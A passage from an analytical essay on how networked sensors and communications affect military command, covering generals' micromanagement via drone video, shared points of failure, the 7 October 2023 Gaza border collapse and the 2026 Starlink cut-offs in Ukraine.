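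Operation Anaconda, an American attack on Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Khot valley in 2002, had the same problem, although the interference came from distant headquarters rather than from helicopters. According to Singer, Predator drones sent live video of the battle to bases and offices around the world. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the ground forces, found the result "disruptive". Officers from Tampa to the Pentagon felt able to join in. Staff at higher headquarters rang his staff with suggestions, and some wanted details for their own generals' morning briefings.

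The video also misled commanders. At one point American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan called for Americans to be there. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated the division's artillery and air support, said that commanders focused on what the drone showed and neglected everything outside the picture, which was often more important.

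A map misled General Tommy Franks, the overall commander, in much the same way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Singer reports that Franks looked at Blue Force Tracker, saw no Iraqi units near some of the army's V Corps, concluded that the Americans were idle, and berated his land commander. The V Corps units were in one of the hardest fights of the campaign, against groups of irregulars too small to have their own symbols on a map at that scale.

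The same system worked well for Marcone at Objective Peach because he used it only to locate a friendly brigade and supplied the local knowledge himself. Franks used it to judge whether people were fighting, which it could not show him. Local knowledge like Marcone's is hard to send to higher command over a communications link.

Some of the officers Singer interviewed received very detailed orders from generals. While a special forces captain was hunting an insurgent who had escaped a raid, a brigadier general four levels above him, watching from Baghdad, told him where to put individual soldiers. A four-star general, two three-star generals and a two-star general all told a battalion commander in Iraq where to position his units during one battle.

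When several superiors can reach the same unit, they may give it conflicting orders. A marine officer in Afghanistan received orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to only patrol within five miles of his base. He was a veteran of the 1991 Gulf War and felt confident enough to risk his career on his own choice, so he took the town. A less experienced officer might have waited for the commanders to agree, and over-centralisation would then have led to paralysis.

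Singer's essay is good evidence that these things happened but poor evidence of how often, because officers remember interference and enjoy telling stories about it. The essay doesn't count the times a general watched and kept quiet, or stepped in and was right. It does give the general's reasons for stepping in, which are that nobody knows a commander's intent better than the commander, that subordinates have lost battles by misunderstanding it, and that a general who is following events can change a plan that no longer fits them.

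The essay also describes harm that would occur even if every intervention were correct. While a general chooses bombs, nobody is doing the general's job, because captains cannot take over strategy. The captains also lose practice. A former Predator squadron commander accepted that a general with four large screens might step in and rescue the situation, but he worried that a lieutenant would learn from this that the people in the rear are smarter, and would later become a colonel or a general without ever having made such decisions. In the model's terms, *z* falls a little with each intervention, and restoring it takes years.

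Interference from above also slows the decisions that lower levels still make. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* gives the example of the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to targets. Preparing one took 24 hours in the Vietnam War, but 72 to 96 hours in the 1991 Gulf War and again in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, despite much better computers and sensors. According to the article, the highest headquarters could not speed up much, so lower units slowed down to match it. There may be other reasons, such as allied governments having a say in the choice of targets over Kosovo. The in-flight targeting of 2003 also suggests that networking did not make a long cycle necessary.

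Simonetti and Tripodi compare the change to a coach becoming a chess player. A coach prepares a team and then has to let it play, whereas a chess player moves each piece. They suggest that when everyone from the squad to the regional command sees the same picture, the headquarters in between may lose their purpose. If so, the general loses the staff officers who would have pointed out what the picture omits.

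### Lebanon, 2006

After Israel's war against Hezbollah in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, Israeli critics complained that senior field commanders had stayed in command posts inside Israel, watching the battle on plasma screens, instead of going forward with their troops. People often cite the war as an example of over-centralisation for this reason, but the complaint is partly about distance. A brigade commander at a screen may be taking too many decisions away from the battalions, or may be too far away to understand and encourage them.

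The Winograd Commission, the government's inquiry into the war, published its final report in January 2008. It found serious failings in decision-making and staff work among both the political leaders and the high command. It concluded that Israel had gone to war without choosing between a short, heavy blow from a distance and a large ground operation, and that its leaders then put off the choice for weeks. More initiative from brigades and battalions could not have made up for this delay, because only the cabinet could decide whether to launch a large ground operation. Lebanon is therefore a weak example of communications drawing decisions upwards, and a better example of paralysis at the top, with leaders slow to make decisions that were properly theirs.

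### The argument for the edge

Supporters of networks knew about this danger and thought armed forces could prevent it by design. In *Power to the Edge* (2003), David Alberts and Richard Hayes argued that armed forces should use networks to move power to the "edge" of the organisation, the people who deal directly with the enemy and the surroundings. Senior commanders would set the aims and rules of engagement, allocate resources, and mostly leave people at the edge to coordinate with one another. Anyone with information would post it on the network without waiting for a headquarters to process it, and whoever needed it would retrieve it.

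In terms of the model, Alberts and Hayes wanted to use networking to raise *z*. A company commander who can look up the neighbouring company's position, the state of the road and the latest drone picture has less need to ask anyone. The findings on ERP suggest that this can work, at least in factories. But Alberts and Hayes were recommending a way to use networks, and commanders with the same equipment can use it differently. In *Tactical Generals*, Singer thought that experience with drones had so far been the opposite of what the network's supporters expected.

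An army can keep more of both if it can separate the flow of information from the flow of orders. Alberts and Hayes want information to go everywhere, including to the top, and they rely on doctrine, training and good sense to stop generals from acting on it. If generals intervene because they fear blame, good sense may not be enough, since a general who holds back takes a personal risk for the army's benefit. A rule about who has the right to make each decision would help more, provided that investigators also respect it afterwards and don't ask the general to explain a decision that was a captain's to make.

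### When the centre should decide

Some decisions belong at the top, such as which aircraft air defence batteries should fire at. Suppose four missile batteries, each with one missile ready, face four bombers, all within range of every battery. If each battery picks a bomber at random without talking to the others, they will fire at 2.7 different bombers on average and cover all four only 9 per cent of the time. A controller who assigns the targets covers all four every time. A battery may also be unable to tell from its own radar which aircraft are friendly and returning home. Someone with a wider picture has to tell it, because a mistake could kill pilots on its own side.

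The batteries could do nearly as well with a shared display and a simple rule, such as that each battery engages the bomber in its own sector. This is the self-synchronisation that Alberts and his colleagues described, and it works as long as the attack fits the rule. If all four bombers come through one sector, the rule leaves three batteries idle, and a controller becomes useful again.

A similar argument supports holding scarce long-range weapons centrally, but only if brigade can compare targets quickly. Suppose three battalions each find a target for a brigade's only missile, and each target's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the missile goes to whoever asks first, the average value is 50. If brigade sees all three targets and picks the best, the average is 75. If targets have a 0.9 chance of surviving each hour, as in the earlier example about waiting for a report,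 a two-hour comparison reduces that average to 61. A four-hour comparison reduces it to 49, slightly worse than giving the missile to the first battalion that asks.

The risk of escalation is the strongest reason for central control, because the consequences fall mostly on people the unit cannot see. A company that shells a mortar across a border may be making a sound tactical decision and also bringing another country into the war. Only a government can weigh that risk, and it has the right to do so regardless of how well it understands mortars. But the same communications link that lets ministers forbid the shot also lets them decide where to place the guns. Michael Wynne, a former secretary of the U.S. Air Force, had this in mind when he told Singer he feared "taking LBJ all the way down into the foxhole", a reference to President Lyndon Johnson's interference in air operations over Vietnam.

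In all these cases the centre has something the unit lacks, whether a view of the other batteries, a comparison of targets or responsibility for the wider war. Drone video of one compound gives a general no such advantage, because the captain can watch it too. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* treats centralisation as a spectrum and says a commander should move along it as the mission requires. That is sensible, but doing so during a battle requires communications, which an enemy may already have cut.

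Air defenders deal with this by having headquarters set in advance how freely the batteries may fire. Under "weapons free" they may engage anything they have not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Headquarters controls the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft, while each battery decides on its own shots within the limit. A battery that loses its link to headquarters still knows what it may do, although the limit may be out of date if friendly aircraft have since moved into the area.

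## How linked sensors and communications fail together

An air defence battery that loses its link to headquarters still has its own radar and standing orders. A force is much worse off if its sensors, radios and headquarters all fail at once, and linking them can make that more likely.

### Links in a row and links side by side

The video of the vehicles at the bridge may have to pass through six links: the drone's radio, a relay on a hill, a ground terminal, a satellite service, a server and a screen at battalion. Engineers call this arrangement a series, because the video arrives only if every link works. If each link works 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all six work together about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), so the battalion lacks its video more than a quarter of the time. A command aid whose model runs on a supplier's computers would add a seventh link, and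 on the same assumptions all seven would work together about 70 per cent of the time.

Gentry (2002), a retired lieutenant colonel in the U.S. Army Reserve, objected that network-centric warfare needed thousands of computer systems "functioning in unison". If a force needed a thousand systems at once, and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working together only 37 per cent of the time. This is a worst case, because no real operation needs every system at every moment.

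Spare routes make communication more reliable if they fail independently. If a battalion has two independent routes to brigade, each working 90 per cent of the time, both are down only 1 per cent of the time, so the battalion can get through 99 per cent of the time. But if both routes use one satellite service that itself works 90 per cent of the time, the battalion can get through at most 90 per cent of the time, however many terminals it adds to that service. The satellite service is a shared point of failure, one component on which several apparently separate systems depend. Battalion staff can easily overlook it because they see two terminals of different makes and have no reason to check whether both use the same service.

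The same arithmetic shows where spare equipment does most good in the six-link chain.

| Arrangement | Share of the time a report can get through |
|---|---|
| One chain of six links, each up 95 per cent of the time | 74 per cent |
| Two complete and separate chains | 93 per cent |
| One chain with a spare for every link | 98.5 per cent |
| The same, with one switching computer (up 95 per cent) choosing between links and spares | 94 per cent |

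Twelve links can form two separate six-link chains or one six-link chain with a spare for every link. The second arrangement is more reliable because each spare can replace its failed counterpart, but something has to do the switching. If a single computer does it, most of the advantage disappears and the enemy has an obvious target.

All these figures are averages over chance breakdowns, so they don't account for an enemy who chooses what to attack. A satellite service that is up 99.9 per cent of the time is down for less than nine hours a year. But if an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of knocking it out on the morning of an attack, that is the figure that matters that morning, and it can't be estimated from the service's past reliability. The enemy will also look for the component whose loss stops the most equipment, which is usually the shared one.

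Links can fail together without sharing a component if they share a weakness. Ten communication masts that each break down 1 per cent of the time will almost never all break down by accident in the same hour. But if a small bomb dropped from a drone can disable one mast, the same kind of attack will probably work on the other nine, so an enemy with ten drones could disable them all.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

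Jacquelyn Schneider used this weakness as the basis for an argument about the causes of war in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Her capability/vulnerability paradox is that the more a force gains from digital links, the more an opponent gains by striking them first. She distinguished digitally enabled forces, which fight better with these links but can do without them, from digitally dependent forces, which cannot manage without them. In her view few if any states were fully dependent, but the United States, Britain and increasingly China were heading that way.

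Schneider illustrated the trade-off with the radar of the SA-3, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The original analogue radar is hard to read, needs a well-trained crew and can take only a few instructions from headquarters. A digital upgrade accepts targets from other sensors. Its advertised chance of a kill is between 0.72 and 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the original, though advertised figures deserve some caution. But the upgrade also gives an attacker software and a network connection to target, and its crews may lose the skill to notice when someone is deceiving the radar. She cited unconfirmed reports that Israel may have used a cyber attack to shut down Syria's upgraded air defences before an air raid in 2007.

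An invented example shows why a sensible planner might still choose dependence. Suppose an enabled force has a strength of 150 with its links and 100 without them, while a dependent force has 200 with them and 40 without. If the planner expects to lose the links 10 per cent of the time, the dependent force averages 184 and the enabled one 145. The dependent force is stronger on average until the chance of losing the links passes 45 per cent. But cutting the links removes 160 points of strength from the dependent force and only 50 from the enabled one, so an opponent will put more effort into cutting the dependent force's links. If that effort raises the chance of losing them to 60 per cent, the dependent force averages 104. The planner wrongly assumed that the equipment alone determined the 10 per cent figure, when it also depended partly on which force the planner chose.

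Schneider concluded that both sides in a crisis would have reasons to attack early. The weaker state cannot win unless it cripples the stronger one's networks, so the stronger state has reason to destroy the weaker one's means of attack first. She compared this to Japan's dependence on oil in 1941, when an American embargo helped persuade it to attack Pearl Harbor.

Schneider's claim that an attacker will strike the links early is better supported than her claim that dependence makes war itself more likely, which rests mostly on analogy. A government considering a first strike has to believe that it will work, and attacks on networks are hard to rehearse against the real target. Schneider also relied on a consensus that attackers had the advantage in cyberspace, and she accepted that this could change. In the more guarded abstract of her later article, *The capability/vulnerability paradox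 and military revolutions*, she wrote that greater centralisation and dependence on data "could" move states towards instability.

She proposed keeping manual methods, training people to use them, and planning campaigns that can succeed without the network. She admitted that this costs money and takes training time away from the digital systems that make the force effective.

### Objections to one big network

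Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied industrial accidents, thought complex networks would be dangerous even without an enemy attack. When many parts interact, small errors that are harmless on their own can combine in unforeseen ways. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in, the whole system can crash. *Net-War Questioned*, a short article, quotes his prediction of "the fog of war being replaced by the fog of systems".

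This concern is different from the 74 per cent figure, which can be calculated only if someone lists the links and knows how each one fails. Perrow doubted that anyone could make that list for a network of this size. For example, an update to the map software might change how it records the time, and the artillery computer might then reject every new target as out of date, even though both programs were working as their makers intended.

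Perrow recognised that services cannot easily share information when each builds its own system, but that merging the systems gives an adversary one large target. He wanted war games in which organisers cut communications, fed in false information and removed commanders at each level to see how subordinates filled the gaps. He also pointed to a 1999 exercise in California, in which a side with cheap walkie-talkies beat one with handheld screens that showed its opponent's positions. The screens were too complicated to use under pressure, so the exercise is better evidence of bad design than of fragile networks.

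Maggie Smith, an army cyber officer, and Jason Atwell, an intelligence analyst, made a similar objection to Joint All-Domain Command and Control in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Pentagon officials had explained the programme to Congress by comparing it to Uber, whose software matches passengers with drivers much as the new system would match targets with weapons. Smith and Atwell asked what happens when the phone has no signal. In their view, the programme's supporters assumed a working network and said little about how it would survive an attack. They added that every new device gives an intruder another way in, and that breaking into one of several separate systems does not give access to the rest.

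Smith and Atwell's main example was the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. Just as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, modems across Europe stopped working, including some that belonged to Ukraine's defence establishment. The satellite was unharmed. Smith and Atwell thought the most likely cause was a corrupted update sent through the central system that maintained the modems. They wrote that the attack wiped out the Ukrainian military's ability to communicate. That is probably an overstatement, since Ukrainian forces had other links and continued to direct the defence of Kyiv. The attack is still a clear example of a shared point of failure, because one intrusion disabled equipment across several countries, even though that equipment looked independent to its owners.

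When the Russians' new radios failed, in part because encryption keys arrived late, soldiers used mobile phones instead. The phones worked, but the Ukrainians listened in and located the soldiers, which could get them killed.

Smith and Atwell were criticising a plan that nobody had yet tried in a major war, so they had identified a lack of evidence rather than a recorded failure. People who want a test often cite Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in summer 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the side playing a hostile state in the Gulf. He avoided radios that the American side could intercept, sent orders by motorcycle courier, and struck first with missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded sixteen American ships sunk. The organisers returned the ships to the exercise and later restricted what Van Riper's forces could do, and he gave up his command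 in protest.

Van Riper thought the exercise had exposed too much faith in technology and that the organisers had then arranged the result. Joint Forces Command, which ran it, replied that it had other concepts to test over the following weeks and needed a fleet for that. Others have argued that the simulation made the boats and couriers more effective than they could have been in reality. In any case, Van Riper left the American network intact but gave its listening equipment nothing to intercept. He exploited the assumption, on which several sensors depended, that an enemy would have to use the radio.

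### The Gaza border, 7 October 2023

In the attack on Israel's border defences, sensors, weapons, communications and headquarters failed within the same hour. Israel had completed a barrier along its 65-kilometre border with Gaza in 2021, at a cost of $1.1 billion according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. Its towers carried cameras and machine guns connected to thermal, optical and radar sensors, and soldiers in control rooms behind the line relied on this equipment to watch the fence.

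Hamas began firing rockets at about 6:30 a.m., and soldiers took cover. The noise of Israel's missile defences then hid the sound of snipers shooting at the cameras and the explosions from more than 100 drones attacking the watchtowers, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Middle East Institute says drones dropped munitions on some of the remote gun turrets and into the generators of communication towers, while snipers fired at exposed ammunition boxes. In The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, a lookout at the Kissufim base said gunmen kept shooting the cameras until she and her colleagues could no longer observe the border.

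The surveillance system sent and received its signals through cellular towers, so the attackers could disable it by hitting the towers instead of every camera. The New York Times' *How Israel's Feared Security Services Failed to Stop Hamas's Attack* cites Israeli officials as saying that the system was useless without the towers, and that soldiers in the control rooms received no alarms when attackers broke through the fence. The towers shared a weakness, because each had a generator that a small drone could reach.

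Some details are disputed. A source quoted in Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025) said that Hamas's suicide drones did no significant damage, though that may not include the drones that dropped explosives. The army denied that a cyber attack caused the blackout. Israel's defence ministry maintains that the barrier's sensors gave early warning and live information. That could be true of the first minutes, or of some stretches of the fence, without contradicting the soldiers who received nothing.

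Fighters then crossed the fence in about 30 places by early counts, and in more than 100 according to *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024). Some attacked the base at Re'im, which held the headquarters of the Gaza Division and both brigades responsible for the border. Yom Tov Samia, a former head of Israel's southern command, called it a mistake to put all three commanders in one place so close to Gaza. The base was a shared point of failure for command, much as the cellular towers were for the cameras.

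The Irish Times' *Where was the Israeli military on October 7th* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a near blackout of communication at the headquarters that coordinated troops across the south. An officer from the division telephoned the high command's bunker in Tel Aviv to report that his base was under attack and request all available reinforcements, but he could not say how large the attack was. The bunker issued its first deployment order at 7.43. At noon, officers in the south still thought that about 200 gunmen had entered Israel, about a tenth of the actual number.

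Israeli troops prevented Hamas from capturing the whole base. A later army inquiry, reported by The Times of Israel, found that the division's commander was shut in his command centre, trying to run the fight along the entire border, while the forces defending the base around him fought without any coordination. Army sources told The Jerusalem Post that the high command kept asking him for updates even after parts of the army had declared a full-scale war. The army concluded that Hamas had effectively defeated the division for several hours, and JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* quotes its finding that this "was not understood in real time". The General Staff might have become alarmed sooner if the division had gone completely silent, but it still answered calls even though it could not see its own border.

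With the division and brigades out of action, the General Staff had to deal directly with battalion and company war rooms along the whole front. This unplanned centralisation gave senior officers far more subordinates than they could handle. Units improvised, and officers of the Maglan commando unit got information from Refael Hayun, a civilian living about eight kilometres from Gaza, who watched Hamas's videos online and passed on messages from people in hiding. Even so, one Maglan team did not learn until 11 a.m. that Hamas had stormed the village of Kfar Aza.

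Israel's official investigators blamed both technology and mistaken assumptions about Hamas. The Center for Israel Education's (2025) summary of the army's February 2025 report lists over-reliance on technological surveillance separately from underestimation of Hamas's intentions and capabilities. The army found "a significant and continuous gap" between its assessments of Hamas and reality, as quoted in the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, published its own findings that March. According to Michigan Public's (2025) summary, Israel had expected any major attack to come from several fronts at once, had followed a policy of calm that let Hamas build up its forces, and had believed the barrier was stronger than it was.

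Israeli assumptions about Hamas probably did more damage than the equipment failures. Israeli intelligence had obtained a 40-page Hamas plan more than a year before the attack, and the plan described drones knocking out the cameras and automated guns, according to The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses*. The cameras and communications links were also working when lookouts reported unusual movements near the fence. According to Israel National News, an army inquiry found that these reports reached the division's command, which did not interpret them as preparations for an attack.

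Even a fully working barrier would not have held for long. A senior officer quoted by The Jerusalem Post said its builders intended the above-ground fence to delay attackers by only 15 minutes. About 2 per cent of the project's budget went on that fence and most of the rest on stopping tunnels. About half of the 1,500 soldiers in the area were away for a holiday, and the army had no rehearsed plan for repelling an invasion.

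But the technology and the assumptions are hard to separate completely. Years earlier, after finishing the barrier, the army had moved an infantry battalion away from the border. An army engineer who investigated the barrier's failure said that such long and expensive projects create "excessive confidence". If commanders had taken the invasion plan seriously, they would have had more troops at the fence, and losing the cameras would have mattered much less. But they had fewer troops there partly because they trusted the cameras. The official account is also uneven. Ynet reports that a committee later reviewed the army's inquiries and rated the one on the border's defensive concept as thorough, but the one on the army's general view of Hamas as only partial.

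### Spare routes and quick repairs

Supporters of networks can fairly reply that these failures come from bad design. Perrow himself admired the internet and the American power grids, which had grown gradually, had built-in spare capacity, and left most adjustments to their lower levels.

Repairing a link quickly can improve its availability nearly as much as adding a second route. A link that runs for 90 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is up 90 per cent of the time. Cutting the repair time to one hour raises that to 98.9 per cent, while adding a second, independent link with the original repair time raises it to 99 per cent. The best wartime evidence for fast repair comes from Ukraine, where SpaceX's Starlink satellite terminals began to arrive within days of the attack on Viasat's modems. On 7 October, ordinary phones and messaging services carried some of the information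 that military channels could not. Blue Force Tracker also kept working in Iraq when the microwave relays failed.

How quickly a repair must be made depends on how quickly the enemy can defeat the force that needs it. Ukraine could use replacements that took days to arrive because its army was still fighting. According to The Jerusalem Post's sources, the Gaza Division was defeated before 7 a.m., about half an hour after the first rockets, so even a one-hour repair would have been too late. Engineers would also have had to climb the towers under fire.

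A spare route also has to have enough capacity for the extra load. If two links each run at 70 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other faces 140 per cent and may fail too. The power grids that Perrow admired have this problem. In August 2003 the failure of some lines in Ohio overloaded others, and the resulting blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A headquarters can avoid such an overload by deciding in advance which traffic to drop, such as video, so that calls for artillery fire still get through.

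Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, recommend that forces deliberately subject their own command systems to small shocks, learn from the results, and build in more redundancy than the last shock required. They worry that artificial intelligence tuned for speed could keep issuing rapid recommendations in a situation it does not recognise. They argue for this design but do not test it, though small shocks are about the only way to find a shared component before an enemy does. An army that switches off one satellite service for an afternoon will learn which of its supposedly independent routes depend on it. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed its equipment, because a popular replacement soon becomes a shared component itself, as Starlink did in Ukraine.

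## What the Starlink cut-offs of 2026 showed

By 2026 both armies in Ukraine relied on Starlink. In February, SpaceX disconnected the Russian army's smuggled terminals. In October, Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection whenever they flew above a certain speed. Both episodes show what happens when an army suddenly loses a link it uses every day, though neither tested a language model.

In *Left in the dark* (2026), the British strategy scholar Lawrence Freedman called the Russian case an "unusual experiment". But it had no control group, and several other things changed in the same fortnight.

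### Why Russian units used smuggled terminals

SpaceX has never sold Starlink in Russia. Evidence that Russian troops were using it emerged in 2024, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). Middlemen imported the terminals and opened accounts in the names of people in third countries.

The Russian army's own systems were much worse. Kolomychenko (2026) explains in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* that Russia had spent decades and hundreds of billions of roubles on a digital network to link headquarters, scouts, artillery and aircraft, and it still did not fully work. One Russian satellite system could carry only short text messages. Another was slow because its satellites orbited much higher than Starlink's.

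Starlink carried live video from reconnaissance drones to command posts. Russian officers watched this video and sent waves of attack drones at whatever they saw, according to *Ukraine Is Suddenly on the Offensive, With Help From Elon Musk* (Nikolaienko, Lovett and Matviichuk, Wall Street Journal, 20 March). Commanders also used the link to tell infantrymen where to move. Russian assault troops were slipping forward in small groups through areas where both sides held scattered positions, and The Insider argues that this tactic works only if someone guides the troops and they keep reporting back. Some units mounted transmitters on horses to get a connection nearer the front.

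In late 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubikon began fitting Starlink terminals to cheap strike drones. A pilot could then steer a drone into a moving vehicle 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines, and jamming had little effect. On 27 January 2026 a drone reportedly guided this way hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

### The February cut-off

At Ukraine's request, SpaceX had imposed a speed limit on Starlink terminals by 31 January. A terminal that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes would reboot, which made it useless on a fast drone. On 2 February the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a list of approved terminals and said every other terminal in the country would lose service. Ukrainian soldiers registered theirs through the army's battle management system. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448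 of the war* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the disconnection to 5 February, while Kyiv Post dates SpaceX's decision to 4 February.

On 10 February Russia's own internet regulator slowed down Telegram, a messaging app that many Russian units used to send coordinates, share drone footage and talk to headquarters. In one account Freedman quotes, a drone crew using Telegram could get a moving target's position to the right officers within a minute. The official route, through a unit commander and an intelligence post, could take several hours, although the information was worthless after 10 or 15 minutes. It is unclear how much the slowdown affected the front, because the authorities agreed to postpone it in the war zone and Ukraine's general staff saw little effect on the fighting.

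### How much difference it made

Ukraine's general staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, a fall of at least 40 per cent. The Insider, which reports these figures, also gives an average of about 180 Russian attacks a day for January and February, so the fall was from an exceptionally violent day to a fairly ordinary week. OSW and Kyiv Post date SpaceX's disconnection of the terminals differently, but both place it after the fall began on 2 February.

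Freedman cites a better comparison, between the 130 to 160 clashes a day in the week after the cut-off and the 180 to 200 typical of the Russian winter offensive. The midpoints of these ranges give a fall of about 24 per cent, in line with the general staff's estimate of 20 to 30 per cent. One calculation put the fall in Russian drone strikes at about 15 per cent. These numbers are plausible, but most come from one side in the war.

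Estimates of the ground Ukraine retook vary even more. The Insider gives a conservative figure of 49 square kilometres and another of more than 200, calculated from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. AFP's analysis of the same maps, carried by BSS, explains much of the gap. It found that Russia had controlled 72 of the 201 square kilometres Ukraine retook and had merely claimed the other 129. By 20 March, Ukraine was claiming about 390 square kilometres, but that covered a longer period.

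Russia lost a net 19 square miles across the whole front between 10 and 17 February, according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Feb. 18, 2026* (2026). It still gained 127 square miles over the four weeks to 17 February. February as a whole was the first month since 2023 in which Ukraine regained more territory than it lost, but Ukrinform's *Ukraine regains more ground than it loses in February* (2026) quotes ISW's view that the Russians would very likely stabilise their positions and start advancing again.

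Ukraine's success also had other causes. According to Nikolaienko and colleagues, its counteroffensive in the Zaporizhzhia region had already begun when the Russians lost Starlink. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch Feb 16–20 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine had moved troops there from the Pokrovsk area, apparently in part to show President Trump that it could still attack. Freedman notes that the Russians had few troops on this part of the front.

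Bad weather is a weaker explanation. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* (2026) attributes the slower Russian advance around the new year partly to bad weather. But NV's *Ukraine pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted* (2026), using ISW's figures, reports that Russian forces took 141 square kilometres in the last week of January and only 74 in the week of 8 to 14 February. The weather around the new year cannot explain that later fall, although further bad weather might have contributed.

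Russian units lost their terminals along the whole front at once, but in the same days OSW recorded Russian advances near Sloviansk, north of Pokrovsk and in Kupiansk. If losing Starlink had been enough to push the Russians back, Ukraine should have gained ground in those places too. The cut-off probably added to the success of an attack that Ukraine had the troops to make. This fits ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 11, 2026* (2026), which describes the counterattacks as "localized and opportunistic".

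Russia's defence ministry denied any effect. A deputy minister said that drone troops were as active and effective as before, and the head of military communications said that only individual units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy. These claims are hard to believe. Rubikon had been posting videos of strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear, and The Insider found none after the start of February. Pro-war Russian bloggers also complained of chaos, although Wickham, Nardelli and Krasnolutska, reporting for Bloomberg, could not verify whether such bloggers were at the front or whether their accounts were accurate.

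Some Ukrainian claims, by contrast, overstated the effect of the cut-offs. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said that Russia's entire system of command and control had collapsed. By 9 February he was reporting mass deliveries of replacement terminals to Russian troops. Kolomychenko expected "inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", which is closer to what happened.

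### Radios, cables and bigger dishes

Russian units went back to radios and field telephones, laid fibre-optic cable, and relayed signals forward through chains of Wi-Fi antennas. Some reportedly used paper maps and sent couriers with memory sticks. Replacement terminals used Russia's Yamal and Express satellites. Soldiers complained that they needed an internet connection to look up the code for setting up a Yamal dish, and that wind or snow could knock the dish out of alignment. A Ukrainian expert told The Insider that the large dishes often gave away the positions of company and battalion command posts.

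The radios had a similar drawback. A Ukrainian signals specialist told the Wall Street Journal that his unit began to overhear direct orders about where Russian troops would move, sometimes a day ahead. Replacing a secure link with an insecure one can therefore restore a force's speed but still leave it worse off.

Other Russians tried to get back onto Starlink by paying or blackmailing Ukrainians to register terminals for them. One Russian channel claimed 200 successes. Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services and collected the details of more than 2,400 terminals, along with several thousand dollars in fees.

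Estimates of how long Russia would need to recover were rough. An analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (2026) estimated that Russia would need about three months, possibly longer, to introduce a substitute on a large scale. Ukrainian estimates reported by The Insider were as long as six months. By 20 March, Ukrainian troops thought the Russians had recovered about 60 per cent of their earlier coordination, though this figure was an impression rather than a measurement.

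### What the Russian case shows

There is little evidence of decision paralysis. A Ukrainian special forces commander described a day in February when the Russians spotted a group of soldiers in a house. Two drones soon hit it, but no more came at first because Russian commanders could not quickly tell other pilots where the house was. The soldiers got away. The Russians had decided what to do but were slow to pass it on.

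Russian commanders came closer to paralysis in the first week, when they kept telling their men that the connection would soon return. The men kept rebooting their terminals, which helped the Ukrainians to find and hit them. After several days without a connection, the commanders should have known that the link was unreliable, especially as Ukraine had publicly announced the cut-off. Other Russian units decided quickly and wrongly. Ukraine sent small groups behind them to make it look as though a larger force had broken through, and intercepted messages included calls to abandon positions because of the supposed breakthrough.

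Much of the other evidence of centralisation is second-hand. An officer in a corps of Russians fighting for Ukraine said that captured soldiers had described sending video of their location to prove they had not deserted. Without Starlink, he said, such soldiers did not know what was happening outside the houses they were hiding in. The span-of-control model predicts centralisation when a communications link makes it easy for superiors to solve their subordinates' problems. But Starlink may not have been the original cause. A European diplomat told Bloomberg that new Russian recruits were often inexperienced and badly trained. An army has reason to supervise such recruits closely by any means available.

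The loss of Telegram would have had the opposite effect on who made decisions. Drone crews had used the app to bypass the formal hierarchy, so without it they had to go through commanders to reach the guns. Losing Starlink also concentrated information at the top. Almost every trench had previously had access to it, according to the expert who spoke to The Insider, but afterwards only the higher levels of command had full internet access. Those levels were better informed than the infantry but less able to direct them than before.

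Over-reliance is the best supported of the three problems. Russian units had come to depend on a service that an American company could switch off at Ukraine's request, and most had no replacement ready. One pro-war commentator wrote that his side had prepared in advance and many others had not, so the damage depended partly on preparation. It also depended on the task. Infantry kept fighting with radios and cables, though less effectively, while the long-range drones steered by Starlink largely disappeared. In Schneider's terms, the infantry were digitally enabled and the drones were digitally dependent.

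### The speed limits on Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's fast drones used Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under U.S. government contracts. The February speed limit did not apply to Starshield. From the spring of 2026, Ukraine used it to steer drones into vehicles, supply routes and air defences dozens or hundreds of kilometres behind the Russian front line.

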